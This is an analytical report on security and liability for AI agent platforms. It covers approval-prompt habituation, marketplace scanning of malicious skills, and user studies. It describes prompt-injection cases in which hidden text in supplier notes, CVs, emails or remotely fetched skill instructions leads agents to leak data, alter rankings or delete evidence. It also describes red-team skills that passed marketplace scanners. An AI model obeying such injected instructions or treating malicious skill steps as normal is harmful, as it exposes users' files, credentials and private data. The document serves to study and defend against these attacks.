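An ordinary user would have to spend $10 on checking to avoid an expected loss of $1, so not checking is sensible. The sandbox is worth building because it costs $60,000 and prevents $120,000 in losses. But if users bear the losses, the platform pays the $60,000 and gains only whatever customers and goodwill the sandbox brings. If the platform bears them, it pays $200,000 without the sandbox or $140,000 with it, including $80,000 in remaining losses. It would therefore build the sandbox, and could recover the whole cost by charging each user $1.40 a year.

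The result depends on the assumptions. If the sandbox also disabled features worth $1 a year to each user, its real cost would be $160,000, and it would no longer be worth building. Losing features is a serious concern for a tool like Desktop Commander.

Some users can also prevent a loss more easily than the platform can. At the same odds, someone whose agent can reach a cryptocurrency wallet containing $500,000 has an expected loss of $500 a year, and can remove nearly all of it by moving the wallet out of the agent's reach. The platform may not know that the wallet exists, and only the user knows whether a deleted folder held the sole copy of a thesis. It makes sense to leave some responsibility with people who know these things.

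A contract can make users responsible for supervision, but it can't make them more attentive, and approval prompts are a useful precaution only if people read them. Meta's executives acknowledge that people asked to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Chen and Anwar describe a similar mismatch between companies and their suppliers. A supplier decides how much to spend on security, but its customer suffers much of the damage from a breach and can't easily see what the supplier is doing. They base their theory on the Mixpanel case and don't measure whether a different liability rule would reduce breaches. Still, the mismatch is at least as large for someone who installs an MCP server, because an individual user usually can't demand an audit the way a company can.

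### What liability could do to open systems

A platform that had to pay for the harm caused by every malicious plugin might accept plugins only from large companies with insurance. Independent developers would lose access, and users would lose many useful niche tools. Platforms might also block tools from outside their own directories, which would reduce the freedom of users who understand the risk and choose to take it.

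Volunteer projects are even less able to absorb the cost. In the example, the sandbox prevents $1.20 of losses per user, so it saves more than it costs only above 50,000 users. A free project with 1,000 users would spend $60,000 to prevent $1,200 of losses. It has no subscription fee to raise, and its maintainers could stop publishing after a single lawsuit.

These are good reasons to reject strict liability for everything a plugin does, but they don't justify excluding all liability. Lawmakers could hold commercial platforms responsible for failures in the parts they control, such as a broken sandbox or a missing prompt, and hold developers responsible for their malicious plugins. The EU already exempts non-commercial open-source software from product liability, which protects volunteers without giving companies the same exemption.

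The hardest cases are free projects that have become important products. OpenClaw still depends partly on volunteers, while businesses build on its code. Making it liable like a large software company could drive the volunteers away. Exempting it completely would leave its users with most of the losses while those businesses benefited, unless the businesses became liable for the products they built with it.

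## Whether non-expert users can do what is asked of them

Someone who follows the official safety advice on agents takes on work that companies usually give to programmers and system administrators. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tells users to "be prepared to implement appropriate guardrails themselves". OpenClaw's checklist from February 2026 and Anthropic's best practices for Claude Code contain much of the same advice. The times below are rough estimates for a person who already has the knowledge:

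| Task | Who advises it | Knowledge it takes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a tool's code before turning it on | OpenClaw, IMDA | Programming, and how attackers disguise code | Minutes for a short skill, hours for a plugin, and again after each update |
| Judge the publisher | IMDA, Anthropic | How to check a project's history and where its files came from | Up to half an hour per tool |
| Run the agent on a spare device or virtual machine | IMDA, Anthropic | System administration | Half a day, plus upkeep |
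| Give the agent its own accounts and replace its keys regularly | IMDA | How each service issues and cancels keys | An hour or two, then some minutes every few months |
| Test that the safeguards work | IMDA | What the agent should be unable to do, and how to try it safely | Several hours, and again after big changes |
| Read each command before approving it | Anthropic | Shell commands, and the project the agent is working on | Seconds to minutes, up to hundreds of times a day |

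IMDA wrote its guidance partly for companies, which can give these jobs to trained staff. Its simplest advice for individuals is to keep OpenClaw away from financial transactions and sensitive personal data. That is easy to understand, but following it means giving up a lot of what people want a personal assistant for.

OpenClaw also has a command that checks an installation for unsafe settings. In February, its documentation listed 20 problems that users were likely to see, and the command could fix four automatically. For most of the others, users had to edit settings with names like `tools.exec.host`.

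Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, wrote a skill that scans OpenClaw, explains each problem in plain language and guides the user through the repairs. They tested it with ten volunteers who had no background in computing. Six completed every repair, and the other four, including all three who found the guides confusing, completed some. The volunteers' average score on a questionnaire about their security knowledge and attitudes rose from 3.29 to 3.61 out of 5, but confidence in configuring the software was the lowest-scoring item both before and after.

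The result is somewhat encouraging, but the study was very small and had no comparison group. The helper is itself a third-party skill from ClawHub, and it adds 146 lines of rules to the agent's configuration files. A user who can't read code has to trust it on the same basis as any other skill.

### What people did with earlier warnings

Research on phones and browsers gives some idea of what to expect from users of AI agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory, at a time when Android showed a list of permissions before each installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. A minority noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well.

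Repetition is part of the problem. *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a field experiment that varied the design of a consent dialog for about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. More people accepted when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, which they had presumably clicked through many times. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) used brain scans to study the same effect. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

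People often heed a good warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users responded to more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates, compared with a third of Firefox's.

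Malware warnings are rare and usually right, so users have good reason to stop when they see one. Certificate warnings, by contrast, often appeared on harmless sites. An agent's approval prompts are more like certificate warnings, because they appear constantly and the requests are nearly always harmless.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 15 agent systems and found that most ask users to approve every command or call.

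Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic considers the rate a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users catch harmful requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Claude Code's users reject about 30 in a thousand, so most of the rejected requests would be harmless. Users may reject these because the agent has misunderstood the task. The approval rate would be almost the same whether users caught every harmful request or none.

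Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do object when asked about what they want done. Many also choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

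The best evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, which may explain part of the decline.

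Users might detect more in practice than the testers did. The testers weren't working on their own computers or projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result in support of auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions instead of the user. Still, the true detection rate would have to be several times higher for approval prompts to be a dependable check.

### The number of prompts per harm stopped

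If a share *h* of requests is harmful and a user catches a share *d* of those, the user reads an average of 1 ÷ (*h* × *d*) prompts for each harmful request stopped. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the user matches the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, that is 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136), or about 7,350 prompts. About seven of those would be harmful, and the user would approve six of them.

| Share of harmful requests caught | Prompts read per harm stopped | Harmful requests approved along the way |
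|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7,350 | 6.4 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 20,000 | 19 |

At 50 prompts a day, someone with the testers' detection rate would stop one harmful request about every five months.

Reading the prompts could still be worthwhile. Reading 7,350 prompts at ten seconds each takes about 20 hours, which costs $400 for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour. A stolen password or a deleted database can easily cost more than that. But the assumed rate of one harmful request in a thousand is probably too high for most people. If the rate is one in 100,000, the cost per harm stopped rises to about $40,000, and an ordinary user would be sensible to stop reading the prompts.

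### Not reading, not understanding and being unable to know

A user may approve a harmful request because they did not read it, did not understand it, or could not see anything on the screen that would reveal the harm. Fewer prompts could help with inattention and clearer wording could help with confusion, but neither helps a user who lacks the necessary information.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that partly separates these causes. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user could read the whole prompt and still approve something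 they had forbidden.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
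| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, with the overall consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People made far fewer mistakes when the prompt gave them more information, so carelessness probably doesn't explain many of the mistakes they made with the shortest prompt. The sentence about consequences may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably do worse in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the requests are harmful and nobody is watching.

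Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, found plenty of misunderstanding even among people who had been primed to be careful. They asked 203 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. Each person made 20 sets of decisions, five of which included data the tool didn't need. The researchers asked about privacy first to put people on their guard, and every question carried a warning that the agent might collect too much.

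No participant made the right choice for every piece of data, and only 19% did so for at least 90% of it. Participants shared too much much more often than too little. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the tool needed it, and 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't. The researchers decided what counted as necessary, and some people may not mind giving an app a little extra data. But users who don't know what data a tool needs can't reliably limit the tool to that data.

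Sometimes users can't protect themselves, however careful they are. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM team's tests of a coding assistant whose developers regarded a user's request for a review as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers found that the assistant could read text invisible to the person approving the review, and concluded that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. Users face a similar problem with a malicious skill that looks harmless to any reader, or with a remote server whose code they can't inspect.

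### Noticing that an agent has been hijacked

A user might miss the dangerous prompt and still notice that the agent's results look wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people, who each worked through three tasks with an agent the researchers had compromised. In one task, participants used the agent to choose the best job candidate, and a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking. In another, an email made the agent leak private information and delete the evidence.

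The participants saw either a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes:

| Warning | Noticed something | Noticed something, technical experts | Noticed something, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
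| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside each answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The interrupting alert nearly tripled the rate, but three-quarters of the people who saw such alerts still reported nothing unusual, even though the system had already flagged the output. Alerts helped most when the answer was easy to check. The share who noticed rose from about 10% to 50% with a web search agent, but only from 8% to 15% with a travel agent that inflated a competitor's price.

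Before the test, three-quarters of the participants were confident that they could spot problems with AI, but their confidence had no measurable relation to whether they spotted them.

### Whether developers do better

Li, Dai and colleagues argue that experts are more vulnerable because they judge the quality of the agent's work and forget to question the process behind it. The evidence for this is weak because the gaps in the table are only a few percentage points and the group sizes in the paper's text don't match those in its tables. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise didn't help.

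Expertise does seem to help people find mistakes in code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent. Automatic checks missed 71 errors in the agent's programs, and participants found and fixed 28 of them. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

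Experience with agents, as opposed to programming, made no difference. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the error. The errors were ordinary bugs, and anything an attacker hid would presumably be harder to find.

Time mattered as well as skill. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the programs they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed the error. A developer who approves a command in a few seconds has the knowledge to judge it but may not use it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had been hired for a coding study, so many could presumably have recognised a clearly dangerous command.

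Developers who review code carefully don't always review their agents' actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But developers who compared the old and new versions of each changed file were more careful about several of the riskiest actions, including access to passwords and changes to live systems.

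There is still little research on developers' decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reported that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents. The studies cited here also don't compare developers with complete beginners on the same approval prompts. A developer may understand a shell command that many other users could not.

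### The case for warnings and education

A defender of user responsibility could fairly object that bad prompts make people look less capable than they are. The browser studies found that most people stop when a warning is clear and credible. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better prompts cut harmful approvals by more than half, and people still approved most of the harmless requests.

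People also seem to improve with experience. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden errors participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the feedback probably helped. In the study by Li, Dai and colleagues, over 90% of participants who had one of the two stronger warnings and noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future. The researchers suggest training people with simulated attacks.

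The effect may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues also included programs that visibly failed their checks. Participants fixed half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that caution fades after one success. Warnings can also backfire. Some participants who missed the attack told Li, Dai and colleagues that the security alerts had made them feel safer, because they took the alerts as a sign that someone was looking after them.

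People do better with questions about their own priorities. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study were cautious with passport details and children's names, sometimes so cautious that the assistant couldn't have done its job. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that OpenClaw users judged risk mainly by what the agent could access, which they decided when they installed it. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't access their files, and another was afraid to connect it to their company's data.

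Those users had decided once, about things they understood. Setting up a rented server takes some technical skill, but an installer could let users choose which folders and accounts the agent can't access, then enforce that choice. Users would still have to make the choice, but they could do so without reading shell commands.

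## What agent marketplaces check before and after listing

Marketplace operators can examine a tool once, before thousands of people each have to decide whether to install it. They also have evidence that users lack, such as the publisher's account history and complaints from earlier users. Some operators use this evidence much more than others. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, is the best-documented case, because its operators added most of their checks after attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills.

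### How ClawHub built its checks

In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account, according to Snyk, which sells code-scanning tools. ClawHub did not require a security review and had no code signing, which lets users verify who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, then raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues. In early February, VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, linked 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account in *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

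One of those 314 skills, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, so no antivirus engine flagged it. Its set-up instructions told users to download and run a program, which was the malware. VirusTotal caught it with Code Insight, a newer tool that uses a language model to summarise what a skill would do. A careful reader could also have spotted the download, but legitimate skills often have similar set-up steps, and users are accustomed to following them.

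OpenClaw partnered with VirusTotal after these discoveries, The Decoder reported. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, ClawHub uses the scan results to decide how to handle each skill. It can approve benign skills automatically, shows a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans active skills every day.

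By 31 May, when Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of the marketplace, ClawHub had several layers of checks:

1. The publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old.
2. A pattern scanner searches the instructions and code for known signs of trouble, such as commands that read passwords.
3. VirusTotal looks for known malware and for web addresses with a bad reputation.
4. SkillSpector, a tool from Nvidia, looks for risks in what the skill tells the agent to do, such as asking for more access than the task needs.
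5. ClawScan, a review by a language model, combines these results with information about the publisher and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

Signing was still a proposal. OpenClaw acknowledges in its threat model that new disguises can get past the pattern scanner, and that the model review and VirusTotal work only if the marketplace's operator has turned them on.

Attackers adapted to the new checks. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a later campaign of more than 40 skills that kept the malware on convincing fake websites, where VirusTotal's scans missed it. ESET, an antivirus company, says only a few of VirusTotal's engines can analyse skills. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, two of which stole data from Macs. In November, *Over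 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis. Such counts can rise because more attacks get through or because researchers are looking harder, so they don't show whether ClawHub's checks have improved.

### What the scanners flag and what they miss

Koc and colleagues work for OpenClaw's foundation and Nvidia, which built parts of the system they studied, but their results are unflattering. ClawScan labelled 61.9% of 67,453 public skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

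The "suspicious" label means that a user should look more closely. One skill with this label controls Roku televisions and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It is genuine, but it can also receive commands through channels that its description doesn't properly disclose. Some skills labeled "malicious" may not harm the person who installs them. For example, ClawScan gave this label to a browsing skill that openly promotes ways around websites' bot checks.

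At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the catalogue. In 82% of those cases, only one scanner raised a concern, and all three flagged 468 skills. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different kinds of danger, so a marketplace shouldn't rely on any one of them.

That conclusion is sound, though one of the figures behind it is misleading. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills because it produced no result for the other 192.

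Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would be much too strict. VirusTotal alone flagged 5,225 skills, and ClawScan labelled only 150 of these malicious, so ClawHub would have had to remove about 34 other skills for each one labelled malicious. If ClawHub showed a warning instead, more than a third of the catalogue would carry one, and users would probably learn to ignore it, as many learned to ignore browser warnings about faulty certificates.

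ClawScan's labels also come from a model, and people haven't checked most of them. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) tested the checks more directly, with four deliberately harmful skills. The first attempt got past ClawHub's review and VirusTotal. Other test skills passed Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by skills.sh, a catalogue run by the software company Vercel. Three of the four skills took less than an hour to make.

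Four successes show that a determined attacker can beat the scanners, but not how often the scanners miss real attacks. An attacker with access to a scanner can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, then publish only that version.

Trail of Bits also found that some legitimate skills look dangerous. Anthropic's official skills for Office files include a script that makes another program load extra code, apparently to work around a restriction in Anthropic's own sandbox. Malware often does the same thing. A scanner has to either accept the explanation given for the code, which an attacker could fake, or reject a legitimate skill from a well-known company.

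### How other catalogues compare

Anthropic and OpenAI are more selective than ClawHub because they review tools before listing them in their directories, but neither promises a security audit.

The official MCP registry checks less by design. When the MCP project launched it as a preview in September 2025, the registry listed servers without hosting their code. It checked that publishers controlled the GitHub account or web domain in their server's name, which makes it harder to impersonate a company. It left security scanning to the package registries that store the code and to other catalogues that reuse its entries.

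| Catalogue | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Account age, pattern scan, VirusTotal, review by a language model | Scans new versions and rescans active skills daily |
| Anthropic's directory | Review against listing criteria, but no security audit of MCP servers | Promises ongoing reviews, but accepts no duty to monitor |
| OpenAI's app directory | Review, but no promise that the app is safe | May remove apps; company workspaces keep a frozen tool list until an administrator approves changes |
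| Official MCP registry (at launch) | Proof that the publisher controls the account or domain | Could remove malicious entries that people reported |

Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for not auditing remote servers, because the code runs on the supplier's machines and the supplier could replace it after an audit. The excuse is weaker for local servers and skills, because Anthropic could examine the same files that users download.

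### How many skills are vulnerable or malicious

A vulnerable skill contains a mistake that someone could exploit, such as a password written into its code, while a malicious skill is designed to attack its user. Vulnerable skills are far more common, so headlines that combine the two make malicious skills seem much more common than they are.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community catalogues that require no security review. They analysed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates, very short files and other unsuitable entries. Using software that combines fixed rules with language-model analysis, they found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these skills. The odds of having a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for skills containing only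 instructions.

The researchers tested their software on 200 hand-labelled skills. Of the skills it flagged, 86.7% had a problem (its precision), and it found 82.5% of the skills that had one (its recall). If those rates held for the whole collection, the false alarms and missed problems would nearly cancel out, and the true share of skills with a problem would be about 27% (0.261 × 0.867 ÷ 0.825).

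The researchers also report that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". This isn't a reliable estimate of the share of malicious skills, because they assigned a severity to each pattern in advance and acknowledge that their software can't reliably tell malice from carelessness. The software flagged two-thirds of security-testing skills, many of which contain attack code for legitimate reasons. The study could also have missed some malicious skills, because it excluded 7,353 entries whose repositories had disappeared, which often happens after someone discovers an attack.

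Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from major marketplaces. Snyk counted malicious skills separately and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Several malicious skills were still available when Snyk published the study. According to the study's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), many malicious skills rely heavily on prompt injection, which ordinary malware scanners often can't detect.

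ESET has published the largest count. It analysed roughly 900,000 skills and considered about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

| Source | Skills examined | Vulnerable or suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two community catalogues | 26.1% | Not measured |
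| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Not part of the count | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 13.4% with a critical problem | 76 payloads (about 1.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | 37.8% | 206 (0.3%) |
| ESET | About 900,000 | About 2.8% | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

Koi's share is much higher partly because attackers had flooded ClawHub while it was still small. By the end of May, the marketplace was more than 20 times larger and had introduced its scans. The two figures of 0.3% may match only by coincidence, because companies differ on what they count as malicious rather than suspicious.

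Audits find more risky skills when they define risk more broadly. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which experts labelled 541 skills and found at least one risk in more than half of them. The risks included failing to ask for human approval, which is a real weakness but far less serious than malware.

In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on 35,878 skills submitted to the service. This collection is better for studying attackers' techniques than for estimating how common malicious skills are. People often submit files because they already suspect them, while ClawHub submits every skill it publishes, so the resulting mix may not resemble the skills on any marketplace.

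### The odds for one user

Suppose a share *p* of all skills is malicious and a user installs *n* skills at random. Each skill is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of installing at least one malicious skill is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of malicious skills | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (ClawHub in May, ESET) | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
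| 1.9% (Snyk) | 9% | 17% | 32% |
| 11.9% (Koi's audit of ClawHub) | 47% | 72% | 92% |

Even the lowest row is worrying for software that can read someone's files. But the real odds could be much better or worse, because people don't choose skills at random.

Someone who installs only official skills from large companies faces a lower risk than the table suggests. Someone looking for cryptocurrency tools probably faces a higher one, because attackers prefer subjects that attract people with money to steal. The account with 314 malicious skills offered crypto analytics and finance trackers. Skills from one publisher also tend to be all good or all bad, which violates the formula's assumption that each choice is independent.

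Attackers also work to make their skills popular. Users' risk depends on the malicious share of installations, which can be very different from the malicious share of the catalogue. If three of a marketplace's 1,000 skills are malicious and together attract 10% of all installations, a typical user with ten skills has about a 65% chance of having installed at least one of them, compared with 3% if users chose skills at random. If nobody finds the three skills, the chance is close to zero. None of the prevalence figures above is weighted by installations.

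### Why a clean check may not last

In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless skill to test whether marketplaces would notice if it changed. The skill told agents to fetch further instructions from a web address that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. AIR then replaced the content at the address, so agents received new instructions although the skill itself had not changed. The new instructions collected only the user's email address.

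The scan failed because it covered the skill's files at submission, not the content agents would read later. Daily rescans might not help, since the files would not change. Even a very careful user who followed the link before installing the skill would have found something harmless.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by AIR, which sells security products, that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, after AIR advertised it on Instagram. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the GitHub records, including the proposal to add the skill, its review and the file itself. These records support AIR's account of how the skill was added, but not its estimate of how far the skill spread.

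Real attackers have used a similar delay. Zenity, another security company, found that they had copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Here the harmful change was in the skill itself, so a scan of the new version could have caught it, but approval of the first version was no evidence that later ones were safe. Zenity counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of copies. This is also the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure the number of victims, since one person or automated system can download a skill many times.

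ClawHub scans each new version, but automatic updates can deliver a malicious one before the review is complete. OpenClaw acknowledges this risk in its threat model and recommends version pinning, which keeps users on a chosen version until they decide to change it.

Pinning works only if the platform verifies that the files it downloads are the pinned version. The Plugin4Shell flaw existed because this verification was missing. A user could have studied a plugin, pinned a safe version and still received something else.

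The first check is sometimes wrong. In November, AIR described a campaign it called TrojanPony, in which an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular coding skills since July. The copies installed a Windows program that stole data. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that one copy was still listed on skills.sh and had passed three security audits. Trail of Bits had got past the same catalogue's scanners five months earlier.

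AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware on 26 November. The total overstates the number of separate attacks because 413 were forks, which are copies that GitHub users can make with a click. The total also included 20 repositories belonging to real developers, which the attacker had altered with a stolen login. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports on AIR's discovery and is not an independent count.

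Hundreds of copies remained after the original publisher's GitHub account was deleted, which shows another limit of removal. Deleting a listing also doesn't remove the malware from a computer that already has it.

### Whether agents notice bad skills

If marketplaces miss a malicious skill, the agent might still notice the danger when it reads the instructions. Zhuang and colleagues built AgentTrap to test this. Each task gives an agent an ordinary request, such as editing a document or analysing a spreadsheet, and a skill for the job. In 91 of the 141 tasks, the skill also contains an attack. The other 50 use harmless skills, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

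Ten of the attacks come from widely downloaded ClawHub skills that were malicious or unsafe. The researchers created the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. They ran the agents in a sandbox, recorded each step, and looked for evidence that an attack had succeeded, that the agent had blocked it, or that the agent had never reached it.

The main finding is that agents often completed the visible task while treating the harmful part of the skill as a normal step. This makes it hard to judge a skill by its results, because the user receives the finished spreadsheet either way. The finding makes sense because an agent loads a skill to learn how to do something, so an extra step that seems to belong to the procedure stands out less than an obvious request to do harm.

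AgentTrap can't show how often agents fall for malicious skills in ordinary use, because it balances its attacks across 16 kinds of harm, while real attacks on ClawHub are concentrated in a few. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the agent's environment as well as the model. An attempt to delete project files fails if the platform gives the agent read-only access, even if the agent follows every instruction. Better models may notice more attacks, but platforms can already enforce read-only access.

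### Evidence that users don't have

Users can decide whether a skill is worth having, and can often tell an established company from an unknown account. Other checks depend on evidence that users can't see, or that doesn't exist yet when they click "install".

| Check | Why the user can't make it | Who can |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a publisher's uploads, account records and past complaints | Users see only the public part | Marketplace |
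| Review an update | The update doesn't exist at installation | Marketplace, before releasing it |
| Verify that the download matches the reviewed version | The platform handles the download | Platform, using a fingerprint from the marketplace |
| Limit what newly fetched instructions can make the agent do | The content can change after every review | Platform |
| Warn people who have already installed a malicious tool | They don't know that anyone has discovered it | Marketplace and platform |

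In ClawHub's own data, no scanner had raised any concern about 50 of the 206 malicious skills. ClawScan instead based its verdicts on the skills' origin, metadata and moderation records, much of which an ordinary user couldn't have consulted.

Marketplaces can offer only limited protection, partly because people can install skills directly from GitHub, where ClawHub's rules don't apply. A visible seal of approval may also make users less careful, and the skills.sh listing with three passes shows how harmful that could be. Trail of Bits thinks no amount of scanning can make public marketplaces safe. It advises organisations to keep small collections of skills that someone they trust has reviewed, and it offers one of its own.

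That suits a company with a security team, but someone using OpenClaw at home has nobody to maintain such a collection, so without a marketplace's review they would usually have no review.

Human review would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 25,504 suspicious skills would take about 6,400 hours, or three and a half years for one full-time employee. A large company could afford this more easily than a volunteer project, though new skills and updates would keep adding to the work. Reviewing the most-installed skills first would protect more people for the same effort.

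Some of the other checks don't require judging whether a skill is malicious. A marketplace can hold back an update until its scans finish, and a platform can refuse a download that doesn't match the reviewed version. Neither check would have stopped AIR's skill, because its files never changed. To stop it, the platform would have had to treat the fetched page as untrusted text and restrict what the agent could do after reading it.

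## Browser extensions: permissions, review and hijacked updates

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature such as ad blocking or grammar checking. Many extensions can read the pages a user visits, including their email and bank account. Browser makers have dealt with malicious extensions for well over a decade, and they have gradually taken over security decisions that they once left to users.

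### From open installation to controlled stores

Early Firefox add-ons could change almost anything in the browser and access files on the computer. Other programs could add extensions to a browser without the user's knowledge. *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014) demonstrated ways to bypass the prompts meant to prevent this in Chrome and Firefox.

Adware companies were silently installing browser extensions that changed people's home pages and inserted advertisements. Google responded in May 2014 by requiring Chrome users on Windows to install extensions from its Chrome Web Store. Over the next two years, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began requiring its own signature on every extension, but let developers distribute signed extensions from their own websites. In 2017, Firefox replaced its old add-on format with one like Chrome's, which requires extensions to declare the permissions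 they need.

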